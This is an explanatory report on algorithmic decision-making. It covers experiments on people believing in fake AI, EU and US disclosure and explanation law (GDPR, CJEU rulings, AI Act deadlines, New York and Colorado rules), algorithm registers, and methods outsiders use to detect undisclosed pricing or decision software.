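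Participants gave the gauge a median rating of 5 on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Some tested the gauge and still believed in it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that it had recognised positive words. Others made excuses for it, including one who wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Three seemed to think it could detect feelings they had not put into words.

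Springer and colleagues call this a small pilot. Four of the 12 participants were the researchers' own contacts, who helped them improve the set-up, and there was no comparison group that saw the gauge without being told it was intelligent. The comments are better evidence than the rating because they show how a person can interpret random movement as confirmation.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues ran larger experiments with comparison conditions in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). In the first, they analysed results from 255 people who solved 20 word puzzles. They told one group that the difficulty would adapt to their errors, and another that an AI would adjust it after reading stress from their faces and heart rates through a webcam. A third group expected no adjustment. All three groups received the same puzzles, and the difficulty did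 not adapt for any of them.

Afterwards, participants rated how well the puzzles had adapted on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.3 in the group that expected adjustment for errors, 4.0 in the webcam group, and 3.5 in the group that expected no adjustment. The false descriptions made a modest difference, and even people who expected no adjustment did not firmly rule it out. People in the webcam group were also more likely than the others to believe the puzzles had responded to their stress.

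In the second experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24 both times. The false description happened to make their forecast more accurate, because they underestimated themselves without the AI. Afterwards, they still thought they had done better with the AI.

Kosch and colleagues removed anyone who failed a quiz on the instructions, including 19 of the 100 people recruited for the second experiment. The results therefore describe only people who had read and remembered the false claim. Some companies do falsely claim to use AI, but outside a laboratory many people would skip such a description.

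In all these experiments, somebody in authority told participants that the algorithm existed. The results show that people readily accept such a claim and then find evidence for it, but not how often people imagine an algorithm unprompted, for example when a clerk sends them a stiffly worded refusal. An applicant who makes that mistake may ask for and receive an explanation of a model that played no part in the decision.

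### Public decisions

Most of this research concerns feeds, videos and gadgets, where a mistaken belief usually does little harm, though losing touch with a friend is not trivial. A mistaken belief about a benefits decision could lead someone to lose their income. People also have fewer clues that an algorithm is involved in a public decision. The Facebook users who discovered the filter had mostly compared one friend's posts with another's over many visits. A claimant receives one letter, rarely sees anybody else's, has no settings to change, and cannot apply many times a day to compare the results.

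The Allegheny County survey is somewhat encouraging, because people who had dealt with a local agency were 2.8 times as likely to know of a public algorithm as people who had not. The ratio was largest for public housing, where people who had dealt with the sector were 14.6 times as likely to know of a relevant algorithm. But even a ratio that large could reflect low awareness in both groups, such as 15% compared with 1%. Among people who had heard of public algorithms, 48% mentioned the news as a source and 24% mentioned direct experience, including that of friends and relatives.

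The sample probably makes the county's residents look better informed than they are. Lin and colleagues wrote to people who had already volunteered for university research, and about one in five replied. They could not invite people without an email address, who tended to be older, less educated and African American. They weighted the answers to match the county's population, but weighting cannot correct for any greater interest respondents had in research or public affairs. The 8% may therefore be too high, at least as an answer to the question they asked.

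Knowing that a county uses an algorithm is also different from knowing that it used one in your own case. To measure the second, researchers could adapt the question about Sarah. They could ask people who recently received a decision to describe what happened between their application and the letter, then compare each description with the agency's records. In some places the records would be unreliable, since officials in Seattle described their own technology without recognising the algorithms in it.

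## What must organisations disclose about the algorithms they use?

A bank or benefits office could clear up much of this confusion by adding one sentence about the algorithm to its letters. An organisation can have a legal duty to tell people that it uses an algorithm without having a duty to explain what the algorithm contributed to a decision, and vice versa. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, but need not mention that software produced them. Under a New York State law on pricing, a shop must disclose that an algorithm used a customer's personal data to set a price, but need not explain why the price is high or low.

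### The GDPR: one condition for both duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the duty to disclose automated decision-making and the duty to explain it in the same sentence. Articles 13 and 14 list what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lists what they can ask for later. All three include "the existence of automated decision-making" and, at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved and the expected consequences.

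That sentence refers to Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so both duties depend on that condition. If a bank's software refuses an applicant by itself, the bank has to disclose this and explain the logic. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and decides herself, the bank may not have to do either, though it must still give the applicant a copy of their data if they ask.

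The timing also limits how much the notice helps. A bank must inform an applicant when it collects data from her, often through a paragraph in a privacy policy. Articles 13 to 15 do not require it to repeat the information in a refusal letter months later. Article 15 is more useful to someone who suspects that software was involved, because she can ask whether the bank makes automated decisions about her without having to show first that it does.

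### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy scores from another company, so it may be unclear which company owes the explanation. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

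The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody could properly explain the refusal. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

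The ruling affects whether such scoring is legal at all. The GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

The court set no figure for how closely a lender must follow a score. The Polish employment offices described earlier, where staff hardly ever changed the program's result, would probably meet the test. The test would be harder to apply to the Allegheny County hotline, whose staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. An applicant can't tell from her own refusal which situation she is in. She would need to know how often the bank's officers depart from the score, and the GDPR does not list that figure among what a bank must disclose.

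### What the explanation must contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that later heard the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good, which contradicted the assessment.

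That court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

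In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, but it did not adopt the whole list as the standard for that explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

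This last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The invented bank could probably comply by sending a letter like the one imagined earlier, with the applicant's score, the cut-off and the income she would have needed, as long as it also named the data its software had used. She would then understand the refusal, but she could not check whether the bank had named all the inputs, which was the purpose of the expert's list of other people's scores.

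Companies can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. They have to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An official can therefore check the company's explanation even when the customer can't. But the process is slow. An Austrian court had found in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU ruled on what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

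### The AI Act's three duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a decision is not fully automated. Sovrano and colleagues distinguish three layers of explanation for high-risk systems: technical documentation, instructions for the organisation that uses the system, and explanations for the people it affects. A loan applicant receives only the third. The Act also has separate rules on telling people that AI is being used, with their own starting dates.

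| Provision | What a person learns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | That they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 26(11) | That an organisation is using a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | What role the system played, and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 December 2027 |

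Article 50 also requires people to disclose deepfakes and to inform those exposed to software that tries to recognise emotions. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), these transparency duties took effect on schedule. One exception is that providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the required machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

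A bank's chatbot therefore has to identify itself as AI, but the same article does not require the bank to mention a scoring model that never communicates with customers. Article 26(11) is more relevant to that model because it covers AI systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, it also applies when the system only advises a human official.

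The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the duty partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were delayed.

Article 86 comes closest to combining the two duties. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision and the system's role in it. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A loan officer who relied partly on a score would have to describe that reliance, which the GDPR might not require.

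Article 86 belongs to a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, and it has applied since August 2026 under the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see who could rely on Article 86 before then. The amendment also exempts companies from the Act's rules for high-risk systems already in use by December 2027, unless they later make significant changes to the design.

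The exemption could last much longer than the delay. If a private bank introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the bank's customers may never gain the right to an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are never changed.

Providers can also take some systems out of the high-risk category themselves. If a provider concludes that its system performs a minor task and poses no significant risk, it must record its reasoning and register the system, but the organisation using the system no longer has to give people the notice. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exception, so it should not cover credit scores. The exception could apply to a program that only sorts documents before an official reads them.

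Together, the two laws leave a gap for ordinary rule-based software:

| | Software decides alone | Software helps a person decide |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | GDPR, and the AI Act if the use is on the high-risk list | AI Act, if the use is on the high-risk list |
| Rules written by people | GDPR | Usually neither |

The AI Act's definition of AI leaves out most programs that only follow rules people have written, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when software decides more or less alone. The man whose housing claim failed because of his mother's savings could belong in the bottom right cell. If a program compared his recorded balance with the limit and recommended a refusal, and an official considered the case before agreeing, neither law would clearly require the office to mention the program. The SCHUFA ruling extends the GDPR's rules to some of these cases, but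 only where officials almost always follow the recommendation.

### Notices in the United States

The United States has no general federal law requiring organisations both to tell people about an algorithm and to explain it. The White House came closest to proposing one in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). One of the Blueprint's five principles was "notice and explanation", which meant that people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them. The Blueprint was never binding, and federal policy changed direction after President Trump took office in January 2025. States and cities have since written most of the rules.

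New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. A business whose algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set an individual price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The customer learns about the algorithm while she can still shop elsewhere, but not which data the business used or whether other people pay less.

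New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. Employers must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary, and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers to see whether the employers complied. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so about 3% of the employers had posted a notice. The other 97% did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such software, and employers may notify candidates by email instead. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide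 for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing has broken the law, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A candidate can't easily report a missing notice, because she would first have to know that the employer used the software.

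Colorado and California have gone further in joining the duty to notify people about an algorithm with the duty to explain it. Under Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, an organisation would have to notify people before using a high-risk system for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. If a decision went against someone, the organisation would also have to give the main reasons, how much the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person could then correct errors and appeal, with a human reviewing the appeal where feasible. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 so they could reconsider its contents.

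California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions will have to notify people beforehand and, on request, explain the logic and how they used the output. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business can avoid them if a person who understands the output considers it alongside other information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's original rules were broader because they also covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision.

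### What an algorithm register contains

All these notices go to individuals, but anyone can consult an algorithm register, even without having received a decision. A register is a public list of the algorithms that an organisation or government uses. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, and several Dutch cities run their own. The United Kingdom publishes records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which it made mandatory for central government departments in 2024.

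A British record starts with a short description of what the tool does and why the department uses it. A longer part covers the supplier, the data, the risks, how the tool fits into the decision process, what human reviewers do and how people can appeal. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly, so a department doesn't have to show that a tool meets the EU's definition of AI.

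Both registers have been far from complete. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the UK had published only 33 records by January 2025 (*Use of AI in Government*, 2025). The Netherlands Court of Audit identified 433 AI systems in central government organisations and found only 5% of them in the national register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). That register has since grown, but a missing entry is still weak evidence that an organisation doesn't use an algorithm.

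Even a complete register would not show the housing claimant whether the office had run a program on his file or what the official had done with the result. He could find an entry for housing benefit and use it as grounds to ask, but he would first have to know about the register and guess that it was relevant.

French law puts the notice in a better place, the decision itself. Since 2017, public authorities have generally had to include it when they base an individual decision on an algorithm. On request, they must also explain how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, where the data came from, and how it weighted them in that person's case. These duties apply whether or not the algorithm uses machine learning, so they also cover the tax formulas that Pégny found difficult to explain to lay people.

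### A Dutch entry for "decision support"

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one register entry in detail to find out what outsiders can learn from it. The entry comes from an unnamed Dutch city whose register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. It describes Avola, a program that helps caseworkers determine whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people have written to represent the benefits laws. The city labels it high-risk, but it may not count as AI under the AI Act.

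The researchers interviewed four city staff members. They also held workshops with two employees of the municipal ombudsman, who handles residents' complaints, and two people from civil society organisations. Six of the eight then received a map of the system based mainly on the register entry, and added whatever they thought was missing or unclear.

The entry was fairly detailed, listing Avola's data sources, the laws it applied and the ways to complain or request documents. It also emphasised that Avola made no decisions and that a caseworker had the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers used that discretion. If they were short of time, or had to justify to a supervisor every departure from Avola's advice, they might rarely depart from it.

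How often caseworkers overrule Avola also matters legally. If they almost always followed its advice, a claimant could cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied. If they often rejected the advice, the city's description would be fair.

The only information about risks in the entry was that the city had completed two assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights. Participants could not tell who had carried out the assessments, what the results were, or whether they applied to the current version of the software. De Troya and colleagues obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the city and found no evidence in it that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but the city had not tracked errors. When asked about error measures, the city had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

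The researchers used these gaps to work out how Avola could harm a claimant. In one scenario, a government database supplies out-of-date information, Avola recommends a refusal, and the caseworker assumes that a program applying the law must be right. The claimant complains, and the city corrects that case without checking whether others have the same error. The ombudsman then asks how the city tested the rules and learns only that it carried out "legal tests". The study does not show that any of these failures has happened, but it does show that the register entry would not help much in detecting them.

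One member of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Her office cared more about how a decision had affected someone than about how the system worked. A study of eight participants and one register entry can't show how registers perform in general, but auditors in Rotterdam had already concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom that city's register was for. De Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers for ombudsmen, journalists and campaign groups, who are better able than most residents to use technical information. They also cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, which found that having to fill in a register made organisations take stock of their own algorithms. That would have helped in Seattle, provided staff recognised which technologies to list.

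### Evidence as well as explanation

The ombudsman's office needed test results and error rates to judge Avola, and CK's expert wanted other people's scores. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that access to such information should be a right. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her credit history, she may fully understand the decision and still be unable to show that it was wrong.

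Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail. The applicant may not know the reason for the refusal. She may know the reason but have no way to test it. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it. She may find an appeals body that has no clear standards. She may win her appeal without the bank correcting its records. Stewart thinks research and regulation have concentrated on the first problem, and proposes a remedy for the second.

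Under his proposal, an affected person could submit altered versions of her application and see whether the result changed. The refused applicant could check whether her low income and missed payment had the effects the bank described. If changing only her sex or postcode changed her score, she would have evidence of discrimination that the bank might never have volunteered. The bank would not have to reveal its formula. In the most sensitive areas, licensed representatives would run the tests on people's behalf.

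To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. He counted a case as successful if it ended in a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

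Among the finished cases, people with at least some access succeeded 93% of the time, while those without it succeeded 9% of the time. In one successful case, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law showed that iTutorGroup's hiring software had filtered out older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. In a case that failed, a Wisconsin court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing even though the defendant could not verify his score. All six failures with full access involved online platforms, which US law shields from many claims over what their users post, regardless of the evidence.

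The contrast is much less informative than the percentages suggest. Only 11 cases without access had finished, so even if they were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. Stewart coded all the cases himself. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations about the software, and no access if their allegations were general. A strong case could therefore count as one with access simply because it was strong. He accepts that the pattern almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court, and argues instead that fairness requires letting people present evidence against a decision that harms them.

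That argument is persuasive, but testing a system has limits of its own. The bank may have changed its model since the refusal, so it would have to keep the version it used and prove that it had done so. Applicants could also test the system repeatedly to find the easiest way past the cut-off.

Some objections concern the policy behind a system, and no individual test can settle them. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI, partly about a French program that flags welfare claimants for possible fraud. The experts distinguished challenges by one person from collective action. They stressed that explanations and appeals achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values they are meant to protect. A claimant might accept that the program scored her correctly and still object to the agency's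 decision to score people like her.

Stewart's proposal also assumes that people know there is a system to test. He classified the main obstacle as a lack of evidence in about three-quarters of the 168 disputes, and as not knowing the reason for a decision in only 7%. As he acknowledges, people who don't know the reason may never go to court, so they would hardly appear in his data. Nor would people who blame a clerk for a refusal that came from software.

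## How can outsiders detect an algorithm that nobody has disclosed?

A notice or a register entry helps only if the organisation writes one. If it doesn't, outsiders have to find the algorithm themselves. They can look at the organisation's paperwork, how it treats similar customers, its public data, or what the people it deals with have noticed. The toolkit's flowchart can't help them find it, because it starts from a technology the user already knows about.

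### Contracts, invoices and manuals

Public bodies buy much of their software, and purchases leave a trail. Under freedom of information laws, anyone can ask for the records. Someone who suspected that a benefits office was using software on claims could proceed like this:

1. Ask for tenders, contracts and invoices for any software that sorts, scores or checks claims. Describing the task is safer than asking about "algorithms", a word the office may not apply to its own tools.
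2. Take the supplier's name from those papers and read its brochures, its patents and its contracts with other offices.
3. Ask the benefits office for the product's manual, its training slides and any risk assessment, which may show when staff use the product and what they do with the result.

In 2019, researchers sent records requests about facial recognition to American police departments. Atlanta's police replied with documents about Clearview AI, a company that few people outside law enforcement had heard of. Its software compared a photograph of a stranger with billions of pictures the company had copied from websites. The *New York Times* reported on the company in January 2020. Clearview had also offered officers free trials, which produce no contract or invoice, and some departments learned only later that their staff had used the software. Private firms such as the loan applicant's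 bank usually don't have to answer records requests.

A request for records can also fail because of its wording. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to summarize visa files for its officers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department maintains Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. An official who received a request for "records about AI" could therefore honestly leave Chinook out.

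In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or its use. They advise challengers to document harms early and to map which companies in the supply chain provided what. One of the six responses they found from challenged organisations was to deny responsibility, which is harder to do when there is a contract.

### Identical requests at the same moment

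In a paired test, people who are alike in the relevant respects make the same request, and investigators compare the answers. Civil rights groups have long used such tests to catch landlords who turn away Black tenants. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a version with hundreds of shoppers. Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, worked with the product tester Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union to find out whether Instacart, an American service for ordering groceries from existing shops, showed different people different prices.

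In September 2025, volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart, chose the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. They chose in-store collection when they could, so that delivery would not affect the price. They then sent in screenshots and answered questions about themselves. The team ran four such tests online and a fifth in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied screenshots complete enough to analyse.

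Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items, and the highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Washington shop had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Everyone was shopping at the same time, so an ordinary price rise could not explain the differences. Comparing whole baskets revealed more. At one Minnesota branch of the retail chain Target, the team could place almost everyone in one of seven groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. A website fault might cause scattered errors, but it would be unlikely to sort shoppers into such consistent groups.

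Instacart confirmed that it ran price tests for some retailers and randomly assigned customers to groups. It had been open with the retailers about this. In 2022 it bought Eversight, which makes software for running pricing experiments. A web page advertising the software said, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

The test established less about what the algorithm was doing. The team compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and none of these explained the prices. That fits the company's account of random assignment, but 193 people spread over five tests would reveal only fairly large differences. Nor could the screenshots show whether the software was raising prices or lowering them. For one box of crackers in Seattle, the prices were:

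| Price | Share of shoppers |
|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% |
| $4.31 | 8% |
| $4.69 | 22% |
| $4.89 | 62% |

Groundwork Collaborative stresses that the top price was 23% above the lowest. But Instacart says that most customers see the standard price, which would suggest that the top price, $4.89, was the normal one. If so, a few customers got 18% off. The estimate that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year is 7%, the average variation in the basket total, of a yearly grocery bill of $17,424. A family would lose that much only if it were in an expensive group every week, which is unlikely with random assignment.

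Shoppers also could not tell from the prices which company had set them. Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

Instacart ended the retailers' price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the findings came out. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test discounts. That matters because the screenshots showed everyone at one Washington shop paying $4.99 for ketchup, but with a crossed-out "original" price that ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Some people therefore thought they were getting a better deal than others. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details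 of its pricing and objected that its notices under the state's pricing law were hard to find. Prices assigned purely at random would seem to fall outside that law, which covers only algorithms that use a customer's personal data.

Researchers can also compare what the same person sees with and without their account. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, had 99 people install a browser extension that ran the same YouTube searches in two windows at once, one using the person's account and the other a private window without it. The two windows showed nearly the same search results for the 2020 US election, but very different chains of videos queued to play next. Researchers more often use invented accounts, which are cheaper and easier to control but lack the messy history of a real account.

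Outsiders can test egg prices more easily than a bank's loan decisions, because anyone can ask for a price. Testing loan decisions would take many applicants with nearly identical finances, and inventing applicants could amount to fraud.

### Sellers who move in step on Amazon

Where prices are public, researchers can look for software without recruiting anybody. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, studied the independent merchants who sell through Amazon. They reasoned that pricing software would probably set a seller's price in relation to competitors' prices, and searched for sellers who behaved that way:

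1. They recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, over about four months in 2014 and 2015.
2. For each seller of a product, they listed the seller's prices in order of time.
3. They made matching lists of three possible targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own price.
4. They calculated how closely the seller's prices rose and fell with each target, and kept sellers with a correlation of at least 0.7 that was statistically significant.
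5. They discarded sellers who had changed the price fewer than 20 times, because a few matching changes could be a coincidence.

The measure in the fourth step, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the order of the prices rather than their size. If no price repeats, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

where n is the number of moments and d is the difference between the two ranks at each moment. Suppose the lowest rival price over five days is £10, £9, £8, £11 and £12, and a seller charges £11, £10, £9, £13 and £12. From cheapest to dearest, the rival's prices rank 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 and the seller's rank 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. Only the last two days differ, by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9. The seller passes the fourth step and fails the fifth, having changed the price only four times. Because only the order counts, the method can also catch sellers who stay a fixed margin above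 their target. Some sellers who followed Amazon charged 15 to 30% more than it did, perhaps to cover the commission that Amazon charges them.

Chen and colleagues identified 543 sellers who were likely using software to set prices. They made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those who had changed a price at least 20 times. A minimum of 10 changes would have raised the count to 918, so the count depends heavily on the minimum chosen.

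Apparent signs of automated pricing can come from the marketplace rather than the sellers. In a trial that recorded prices every minute, 40% of changes came within a minute of the previous one, a pace that suggests pricing software. Chen and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was Amazon's servers, which can take up to 15 minutes to synchronize a new price and may briefly show the old one again. To check, they opened a seller account, listed products and changed the prices at known times.

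The timing of price changes can also suggest that a seller uses an algorithm. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* documents large online retailers that update their prices at regular intervals, which it describes as consistent with automated software. But a shop manager who reprices everything at nine each morning would produce the same pattern.

### How sure can anyone be?

Chen and colleagues had no list of sellers who really used software, so they could not check how often their method was right. An invented example shows what such a list would tell them. Suppose 20% of sellers use software. A certain pricing pattern appears in 90% of those sellers and in 5% of the rest, who might be people who look up the cheapest rival every hour and undercut it by a penny. Out of 1,000 sellers, 200 use software and 180 of them show the pattern. Of the 800 others, 40 show it too. The chance that a seller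 with the pattern uses software is therefore

P(software | pattern) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

This is lower than the 90% that many people would guess. If only 2% of sellers use software, the pattern appears in 18 of the 20 users and in 49 of the 980 others, and the chance drops to 27%. If software is common but 15% of human sellers show the pattern, the chance is 60%. An investigator therefore needs to know roughly how common the software is and how often people show the same pattern without it. The second figure is particularly hard to get for a benefits office or a bank, where managers train staff to apply the same rules to everyone, which makes consistent decisions weaker evidence of software.

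Even if outsiders knew for certain whether a seller used software, they might not know what the software did. A program might change the price by itself or suggest a price that the seller approves with a click, and the price history could be the same. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of the pricing rule from the history. For one product, Amazon's own price seemed to match the cheapest rival's as long as that rival charged more than about $9, and to stay slightly above the rival's price when the rival charged less.

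### The month the petrol prices changed

Outsiders can also reduce the uncertainty by comparing a business with its own past. German petrol stations must report price changes to the authorities as they make them, so researchers have a detailed record for the whole country. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the record for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. Retailers and vendors keep secret which stations have bought pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival's price change.

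For each pricing habit, the researchers split a station's record at every possible week and measured how much better two separate patterns fitted the data than one. The week with the largest improvement is the most likely date of the change. For a station that went from six price changes a day to nine, the average shift the researchers found, the largest improvement would come around the week of the switch.

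A change in one habit was little evidence that a station had adopted software, because 13,133 stations, or 82%, had a significant break in at least one. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if its main breaks in at least two habits came within four weeks of each other. That left 3,323 stations, about a fifth of the total.

Some of those pairs must be coincidences. If a station's three habits changed at unrelated times over three years, two of the changes would still fall within four weeks of each other about 15% of the time. The dates of the changes are better evidence. Coincidences would be scattered across the three years, but more than half of the stations counted as adopters changed in the spring or summer of 2017, around when pricing software is thought to have become widely available in Germany.

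That supposition is open to doubt. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been on sale in Germany since the summer, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active there. Other vendors did have German customers, so the denial does not invalidate the study. But a break in the data shows when something changed, not why, and a petrol brand's head office could have told its stations to watch their rivals more closely. The average response time fell from 64 minutes to 54 after a break, which a human manager could easily match.

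Assad and colleagues also considered whether stations with human managers might look automated because they were reacting to an automated rival. If that were common, both stations in a two-station area would tend to change together, but in most such areas where the team found any adopter, it found only one.

Detecting adoption was a way to learn how the software affected prices. In the 2021 draft, profit margins in areas with two competing stations rose by about 38% where both had apparently adopted it, and did not change where only one had. The published version by Assad and colleagues (2024) reports the same pattern for areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted it. Where every station had adopted the software, drivers would pay more at all of them and have no cheaper station nearby to make them suspicious.

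### Applicants who compare their letters

The people affected by a decision can collect evidence too. Each visa applicant or benefits claimant sees only their own result, but a few hundred of them could pool their dates, circumstances and letters and look for patterns. If an office sent out decisions at three in the morning, or if everyone with savings above a certain figure received the same refusal, they would have grounds to ask whether software was involved.

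Das and colleagues studied how this works for people who want to visit Canada. They collected 3,227 posts from five Canadian immigration forums on Reddit and used a language model to help sort them by subject. About 5% concerned visitor visas, with people asking whether a bank balance was large enough, whether a US visa would speed things up, and whether a family should apply together. One person wrote about a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour stop between flights. He had reported C$1,500 for the stop, and the refusal letter cited insufficient finances. Others compared waiting times. The official estimate for one type of application had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, and someone who had just received a decision said it had taken 270.

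These applicants were trying to work out the criteria, and they rarely mentioned algorithms. The immigration department had already disclosed the software that sorts visitor visa applications by publishing an assessment of it, along with an outside review. The published documents describe a decision tree that sorts applications by complexity and can approve some people's eligibility automatically. Officers make every refusal, and the department states that the officers do not see the software's rules or its analysis.

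The forums could therefore easily mislead someone about the software's role. An applicant who learns that an algorithm sorts the files may blame it for a refusal that an officer wrote. The algorithm is more likely to have affected the wait, since simple applications move faster, but forum posts can't show whether a delay came from the sorting, a staff shortage or a slow security check. Standard wording isn't reliable evidence of software either. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals prepared with Chinook seemed "very generic", but an officer can also paste in a stock paragraph by hand.

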